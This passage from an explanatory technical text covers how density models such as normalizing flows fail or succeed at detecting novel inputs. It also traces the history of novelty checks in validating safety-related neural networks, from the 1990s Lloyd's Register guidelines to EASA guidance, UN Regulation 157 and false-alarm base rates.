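The ratio of two models' densities could help detect house numbers. Images of house numbers take 2.389 bits per dimension to encode under the CIFAR-10 model and 2.057 under a model trained on house numbers, a difference of about 1,000 bits per image. An engineer with both models could flag an image whenever the house-number model gave it a higher density than the CIFAR-10 model did. However, training the second model requires examples of the novelty.

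In 2019, Jie Ren and colleagues replaced the second model with one trained on altered versions of the normal data. This "background" model should learn general properties, such as how often plain areas occur, but miss much of what is specific to the normal class. Dividing the original density by the background density should cancel what the models have in common.

The idea fits the finding by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, that flows learn correlations between nearby pixels and general transformations of images that are not specific to the training collection. Neighbouring pixels tend to be similar in almost any picture, so a model that relies on this will give smooth images a high density, whatever they show. In the 2018 tests, images with a single constant value had the highest density, at 0.589 bits per dimension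 for the CIFAR-10 model.

Joan Serrà and colleagues corrected for simplicity more directly in 2020 by measuring an image's complexity with an ordinary compression format such as PNG. Suppose PNG needs 14,000 bits for a photograph of a dog and 8,000 for a house number (both figures are invented). Glow needs about 10,600 and 7,300 bits at the average rates in the table. That is 3,400 fewer bits than PNG for the dog but only 700 fewer for the house number, so the corrected score rates the house number as more novel, even though Glow gives it a higher density.

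This is also a likelihood ratio, because a compressor that needs L bits for an image in effect gives it a probability of 2^(−L). The correction therefore assumes that the better PNG compresses an image, the more likely that image is among novel images. This seems more realistic for photographs than assuming a uniform density. But a novel image could have the same kind of local structure as the training images and differ only in the object it shows. The density model and PNG might then both compress it about as well as a normal image.

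### Why tables of measurements rarely show the problem

Many novelty detectors work with tables of measurements, such as sensor readings or medical records, instead of images. Kim and colleagues tested a simple flow on all 47 tabular data sets in ADBench, a standard collection of anomaly detection problems. They trained it on half the normal records in each set and tested it on the other half and the anomalies.

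The flow's average AUROC was 0.858, the highest of the 14 methods. A one-class support vector machine averaged 0.656. The flow fell below 0.5 on only one data set, about yeast, where it scored 0.465 and eight other methods also scored below 0.5. A plain density threshold also outperformed the typicality test.

Kim and colleagues chose each method's settings to maximise its average AUROC on the same 47 data sets, so the figures are optimistic for all of them. Their definition of the image-style failure was also strict. It required most of the other methods to beat the flow, and every method that beat it to do so by at least a set margin, 0.3 in the main analysis. No data set met this definition. The sizes of the gaps are more informative. No method beat the flow by more than 0.166 on any data set, while for house numbers in pixel space the flow trails methods with an AUROC above 0.9 by more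 than 0.8.

They attribute the difference partly to the number of variables. Most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. To test this, they converted images into roughly independent features, kept different numbers of them, and trained another flow on the result.

| Normal images | Novel images | AUROC, 1,024 features | AUROC, 30 features |
|---|---|---|---|
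| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.08 | 0.35 |
| Faces | House numbers | 0.12 | 0.47 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.85 |

Using fewer features weakened the failure, but the AUROC stayed below 0.5 in all three cases where it had started there. The number of variables thus affects how strongly density favours one group, while which group it favours depends on the entropies and the divergence. In the Gaussian example, density ranks the two groups in the wrong order even with a single variable. The results on tabular data therefore suggest that real anomalies there are usually more spread out than normal records, or far enough from them to outweigh any lower entropy. A fault that makes a sensor unusually steady would be an exception.

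Kim and colleagues also point to correlation between variables. They estimated how many directions the data really vary in and divided that number by the number of variables. The ratio was at most 2% for four image collections and between 39% and 81% for four of the tables. Of the 28 tables on which the flow was not among the best two methods, 82% had a ratio below 50%. That would support their explanation only if a clearly smaller share of the tables on which the flow did well had ratios that low.

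### Density of learned features

Another way to avoid modelling pixels is to estimate the density of a trained network's features, as the Mahalanobis score does with a Gaussian. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) replaced the Gaussian with a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise step by step, and applied it to the last hidden layer of an image classifier. The method calculates the density by following a version of the data-to-noise process that has no randomness.

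They also extended Bishop's result by proving that when novel inputs have a constant density q(x), ranking inputs as more novel when p(x) is lower gives the highest possible AUROC. The proof works in any space, but q must be constant in the space where the engineer estimates p, so assuming a constant density over features is different from assuming one over pixels.

With features from a CIFAR-10 classifier, the diffusion density detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.933. The earlier figure of 0.064 came from a different model as well as from pixels, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the features. Collections that look more like the training images gave mixed results:

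| Classifier trained on | Diffusion density | Simple Gaussian density | Best of six established methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.873 | 0.692 | 0.906 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.762 | 0.705 | 0.811 |
| ImageNet-200 (200 classes) | 0.522 | 0.709 | 0.837 |

On ImageNet-200, the diffusion model was hardly better than chance and worse than a Gaussian that ignores correlations. Järve and colleagues suggest that their model was too small or trained too briefly for 200 classes, but they did not test this. Their optimality proof cannot explain the result, since it assumes a correct density and uniform novelties. Features can make density useful, but a more flexible density model does not always improve detection.

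### Adding noise to unfamiliar images

If novel images get a high density because their entropy is low, adding noise to them should lower it. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, first added Gaussian noise only to images of house numbers and left the CIFAR-10 photographs unchanged. As the noise increased, Glow's AUROC rose from a very low value to nearly 1. But a real detector can't add noise only to the novel images, because it hasn't yet identified them.

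Kim and Yoon therefore vary the amount of noise with each image's similarity to the training data. They extract features with a separate network, trained on a large image collection, and find the training image whose features are most similar. If that similarity is λ, the noise has a standard deviation of (1 − λ)α, where α is a constant. An image with a similarity of 0.5 gets five times as much noise as one with a similarity of 0.9. Glow then calculates the density of the noisy image, and an image with a low density is classed as novel. Kim and Yoon report that this corrected the ordering of normal and novel images across ten pairs of collections.

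They also gave Glow the noise without the image, and detection was about as good. They interpret this as evidence that entropy affects the density more than content does. But in this version Glow receives no information about the image except the amount of noise, which depends only on the similarity. The feature network detects the novelty, much as Sun's nearest-neighbour detector of 2022 does, and Glow converts the result into a density. The experiment is therefore good evidence for the entropy explanation but weak evidence that detecting novelty requires an image's density.

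### The constant density in Bishop's argument

Bishop's rule compares p(x) with a constant density for novel inputs. If every possible digital image is equally likely, that constant corresponds to exactly 8 bits per dimension. If one image in a hundred is novel, the rule flags an image only when it takes more than about 8.002 bits per dimension. House numbers at 2.389 and CIFAR-10 photographs at 3.464 are both far below that threshold, so the rule flags neither.

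The rule is correct when novel images are drawn from a constant density. Almost all such images look like static, and no density model can bring their average below 8 bits. But house numbers, faces and clothing are far smoother than static and occupy a tiny part of the space of possible images. A threshold strict enough to catch the house numbers would also flag most CIFAR-10 photographs. The assumption of a constant density in pixel space is therefore wrong for natural images, even with a perfect estimate of p(x).

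The other part of Bishop's argument, that training does not constrain a network where inputs practically never occur, still holds. With many variables, however, inputs may practically never occur near a point of high density. In the Gaussian with 3,072 variables, fewer than one sample in a trillion lies within 50 units of the origin, although the density there is higher than at almost any training example. A network could be wrong throughout that region without affecting its training error. Bishop's pipeline problem had twelve input variables. In a twelve-variable version of the Gaussian, about 1.7% of samples lie within 2 units of the origin, so a large training set would contain some examples near the peak.

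A density threshold is therefore easiest to justify when there are few measurements, plenty of normal data, and a physical reason to expect faults to spread over a wider range than normal readings. Bishop's pipeline could meet those conditions if an unfamiliar flow pattern produced unusual combinations of readings. Learned features have no physical scale from which to predict where an unfamiliar object will fall, so the engineer has to check whether novel examples actually spread over a wider range than normal ones.

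## Novelty checks in the validation of safety-related networks, 1995–2026

A company that wants to use a neural network where a mistake could injure someone must first convince a safety assessor that it is safe. In the mid-1990s, assessors had established methods for comparing the code of ordinary software with a written specification. But a trained network is mostly a list of weights, and an assessor can learn very little from them about what the network will do. Researchers and assessors therefore began to set out what a developer should have to show, including how the system deals with inputs unlike its training data.

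### Outputs as probabilities

At a 1995 conference on dependable neural systems, Bishop said he was not surprised that many engineers thought neural networks were unsuitable for safety-critical work, given how textbooks and software companies presented them. Introductory texts relied on analogies with the brain, which do not help verify that a system works. The manuals for one major commercial package ran to over 800 pages, with long discussions of file formats and menus, but he found no discussion in them of generalisation, meaning how well a network performs on inputs outside its training set.

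He wanted engineers to treat a network as a statistical method whose outputs estimate posterior probabilities, partly because probabilities are easier to check. For example, the average of each output over the training set should be close to that class's share of the set. This is a weak test, since a network that gave those shares for every input would pass.

An engineer can also use probabilities to correct for some differences between training and use. Bishop gave the example of screening medical images for tumours, which are so rare that a developer might deliberately include a high proportion of them in the training set. Suppose half of the training images show a tumour, compared with one in 200 in the screened population, and the network gives a new image a tumour probability of 0.9. The engineer divides each class's output by its share of the training set, multiplies it by its share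 of the screened population, and rescales the results to add up to one. The tumour probability falls to about 4%. This correction works if the only difference is that tumours are rarer in use, but not if the images themselves look different, for example because they come from a new scanner.

He argued that an engineer has to understand the distribution of the input data, the uncertainty in the network's parameters, and the noise in the target values to judge how reliable a prediction is. For the input distribution, he cited his own density check from 1994. But his paper does not specify when in a project to check the inputs, or what evidence an assessor should accept.

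### Rules for each stage of development

Lloyd's Register, which certifies ships and industrial equipment, needed more specific rules because it expected safety-related neural networks to become a new market and could be liable if a system it had certified failed. It started a joint project with Aston University, where Bishop worked. Paven (1996), in *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems*, produced a first set of rules, several of which concern inputs.

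| Stage | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Specification | State the type and range of each input where possible, and any values that could make the equipment unsafe |
| Data collection | Include examples of every relevant failure mode, recorded under the conditions of use |
| Data analysis | Look for gaps in the data, for example by plotting them |
| Design | If the error bars may be biased, provide a way to tell when they are unreliable, such as the density of the training data |
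| Testing | Show that the network has every property the specification requires, such as novelty detection |
| Operation | Monitor whether the density of the inputs stays roughly constant |

Paven warned that a list of ranges describes the inputs poorly, because inputs are often correlated and some combinations may be impossible. Suppose an engine's fuel flow and shaft speed can each be anywhere from 0 to 100% of their maximum, but always stay within ten percentage points of each other. Real readings then occupy 19% of the square that the two ranges define. With five independent pairs of this kind, real readings occupy about one part in 4,000 of the space defined by the ranges, but a range check would accept inputs from anywhere in it.

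A density model can detect impossible combinations, but the assessor then has to judge the density model. Paven considered this hard because there are no correct answers to compare the estimated densities with. An assessor can review how the developer built the model, but testing the result is much harder. *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems* (Fischer, 1997), a second thesis from the project, returned to density modelling and considered how to make a safety case.

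Testing the whole system is no substitute when the permitted failure rate is very low. Paven's example of a suitable requirement was at most one major failure per 100 million hours. A developer would need about 300 million hours without a failure, or 34,000 years on one machine, to show this with 95% confidence by testing alone. Even then, the result would apply only if the test inputs resembled those in use.

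### A sleep monitor with no check on its inputs

*Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications* describes the results of the first trial of the project's guidelines, on two real applications. In it, Nabney, Paven and colleagues recommend monitoring the novelty of inputs to any safety-critical neural network. They expected this to identify outputs that were likely to be unreliable and to test the common assumption that the process generating the data does not change over time.

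The first application was Questar, which Oxford University and Oxford Instruments had developed to detect sleep disorders from recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Clinicians were already using it as a diagnostic aid. Analysing a night's recording by hand, in 30-second steps, took about an hour. Questar took ten seconds and scored wakefulness for every second of the night. The developers had compared its results with hand analysis on 7,200 test samples and tested it under clinical conditions. The assessors called the testing commendably thorough.

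They also reported the known problem that Questar tended to classify novel data as wakefulness. Questar had no check for novel data, and the error bars its developers had constructed were unreliable on new data. Nobody had analysed the effect of using a different type of recorder. If a loose electrode distorts ten minutes of a sleeping patient's recording, the clinician may see ten minutes of wakefulness. That is plausible in someone with a suspected sleep disorder, so the clinician would have no reason to look for a fault.

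The developers probably knew about novelty detection. Stephen Roberts and Lionel Tarassenko had proposed a mixture model for it in 1994, and both co-wrote the 1996 paper that Nabney and colleagues cite for Questar. The assessment does not explain why the product had no such check. One possible reason is that a clinician made the final diagnosis, so a wrong score could do less harm than in an automatic system.

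The second application was an early prototype for controlling a car engine's ignition timing and fuel injection. Engineers usually stored the best settings in tables that divided each input into 16 bands. Experiments had filled only some of the cells, and the controller interpolated the rest. The project aimed to replace this interpolation with a neural network. The assessors criticised the developers for assuming, without testing, that the noise had a constant variance. The existing tables also gave settings for untested conditions, so engine control had faced the problem of unfamiliar inputs before neural networks.

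### Inputs in a safety case

More guidance followed, including Tarassenko's *A Guide to Neural Computing Applications* in 1998 and a development process for networks in critical applications, which David Rodvold proposed in 1999. In 2001, Paulo Lisboa reviewed industrial uses of safety-related networks for the UK Health and Safety Executive. Kurd and Kelly cite this review in *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, and report that networks in safety-critical applications were typically used only for advice, because nobody had produced a convincing argument that they were safe. They also cite Rodvold's process in criticising development methods that leave out hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a system could cause harm.

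Kurd and Kelly wanted developers to produce a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. They proposed four goals for a network's behaviour:

- It performs the intended function, or a safe part of it.
- Its behaviour is predictable and repeatable, even if it continues to learn.
- It tolerates faults in its inputs.
- It does not produce hazardous outputs.

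They define an input fault as any input outside a specified set. The network must either detect and suppress such an input or remain in a safe state, although they make this goal optional for applications that do not need it. The right response depends on the system, since a sleep monitor can leave a gap in its report but an aircraft in flight cannot simply stop.

Limiting a network's outputs can sometimes make novelty detection less important. If an engine can tolerate any ignition timing within certain limits, a simple program can keep the network's output inside them, however unusual the input. This would not have helped Questar, because "awake" and "asleep" are both valid outputs and the danger is that the network gives the wrong one.

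### Operating domains in aviation and driving

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) began to develop its approach to neural networks in two joint projects with the company Daedalean. The first led to a report in March 2020, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, and the second ran from July 2020 to May 2021. In 2024 EASA published more detailed guidance in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning. The guidance requires an applicant to define an operational design domain, the conditions under which the machine-learning component should work as intended. For a camera system that helps pilots land, these conditions might include the time of day, the visibility and the types of runway.

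| | Paven, 1996 | The agency's guidance, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Operating domain | Ranges for each input, with unsafe values identified | Operational design domain for the machine-learning component |
| Data | Good coverage of the relevant inputs, including failure modes | Data that are complete and representative of the domain |
| Monitor at run time | Density of the inputs, and whether outputs stay within their error bars | Range and distribution of the inputs, and performance of the outputs |
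| Response | "I do not know" for doubtful classifications, where the application permits it | A warning to the user, with training in how to respond |

The technical demands had changed little in nearly thirty years. The newer guidance covers the people who receive the warning in more detail, and it comes from a regulator, although as a concept paper it is not legally binding. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for artificial intelligence in aviation.

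Rules for cars specify the fallback in more detail. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways while the driver is not steering. The system must detect when the car is about to leave the conditions the manufacturer designed it for, and signal the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, the system begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre" no sooner than ten seconds after the request, normally slowing the car to a stop with its hazard lights on.

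An input can be novel without leaving the operating domain. A car's measurements of the rain, the light and its own speed might all be within limits while its camera shows a mattress in the road. If the training data contained no mattresses, a novelty score might flag the image. But it could also miss a change that matters, such as a move onto a road that looks like any other but where the system may not legally operate. A developer therefore needs to check both whether the input is novel and whether the car is within its operating domain.

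The car industry has also developed ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for machine learning. According to Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, it sets out a detailed safety lifecycle with repeated rounds of development. The institute applies this lifecycle to a system that detects people near industrial machines, starting with safety requirements and continuing through data collection, algorithm selection and performance evaluation.

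### Treating the monitor as a layer of protection

HSE (2025) proposed adapting four established risk assessment methods to artificial intelligence in industrial systems. In its slides, HSE mentioned dependence on training data, as well as concept drift, a change over time in the relation between inputs and correct outputs. It also said that the presentation does not alter existing guidance.

Layer of protection analysis, one of the four methods, shows how reliable a novelty monitor would have to be. An analyst estimates how often a dangerous situation will begin, then multiplies that frequency by the probability that each independent layer of protection will fail. If a machine receives 100 dangerous unfamiliar inputs a year and the monitor misses 5% of them, the network will process five a year without a warning.

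That calculation needs a detection rate for the novel inputs that will occur in use, but developers usually have one only for the novel inputs in their tests. It also requires the layers to fail independently. A monitor that uses the network's own features may not fail independently of the classifier, because features that don't distinguish dogs from cats can mislead both. A separate density model of the inputs would share fewer causes of failure with the classifier, although it would still depend on the same training data.

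### How many alarms are correct

As with the bearing monitor, most alarms can be false when novel inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is novel, and the monitor flags 95% of novel inputs and 5% of normal ones. Out of a million inputs, 1,000 are novel and the monitor flags 950 of them. It also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 normal inputs, so only 950 of the 50,900 alarms, or about 2%, are correct.

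Conformal p-values can hold the false-alarm rate at 5%, but they cannot raise that 2%, which depends on how common novel inputs are. A stricter threshold can raise it. The following figures assume that the scores of normal and novel inputs follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread.

| False-alarm rate | Detection rate | False alarms per million inputs | Novel inputs missed, out of 1,000 | Share of alarms that are correct |
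|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 49,950 | 50 | 2% |
| 1% | 83% | 9,990 | 168 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 58% | 999 | 421 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 33% | 100 | 666 | 77% |

The best row depends on what happens after an alarm. Questar scored every second, so a 5% false-alarm rate would affect about 1,440 seconds of an eight-hour night. The software could mark these seconds as doubtful, and a clinician would still have 95% of the recording. In a car that checked its inputs once a second, the same rate would mean an unnecessary request to take over about every 20 seconds. Even a 0.01% rate would mean one roughly every three hours of driving. Drivers might start to ignore the requests, and each handover carries some risk.

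Waiting for repeated alarms can help when a novel condition persists. If the monitor must flag three inputs in a row, and its errors are independent, the false-alarm rate for a group of three falls from 5% to 0.0125%, while the detection rate falls only from 95% to 86%. If one group in 1,000 is novel throughout, about 87% of the alarms would be correct. But successive camera images are very similar, so one false alarm will often follow another, and the real improvement would be smaller. The delay could also matter if the hazard develops quickly.

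### Evidence from systems in use

Much of the evidence for novelty monitors comes from tests that their developers arranged. The antenna monitors of the 1990s detected faults that engineers had introduced, as well as a few unplanned disturbances. Researchers working on NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System later combined support vector data description with checks for unstable learning in the network, and reported success on a high-fidelity simulator. Researchers can use a simulator to create failures that would be too dangerous in flight, but only failures they have anticipated.

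Evidence from routine use would include how many novel inputs a monitor detected, how many it missed and how many false alarms it raised. Nabney and colleagues do not report these figures, and the one product they assessed in clinical use had no monitor. Kurd and Kelly propose criteria but do not test them on a working system.

An operator can count false alarms by investigating each alarm, but missed novelties leave no record unless they cause visible trouble. In the example with a 5% false-alarm rate, the monitor accepts 949,100 of a million inputs, and 50 of those are novel. A reviewer sampling accepted inputs at random would have to examine about 19,000 on average to find one novel input, and about 57,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A single example would still be far too few to estimate the detection rate.
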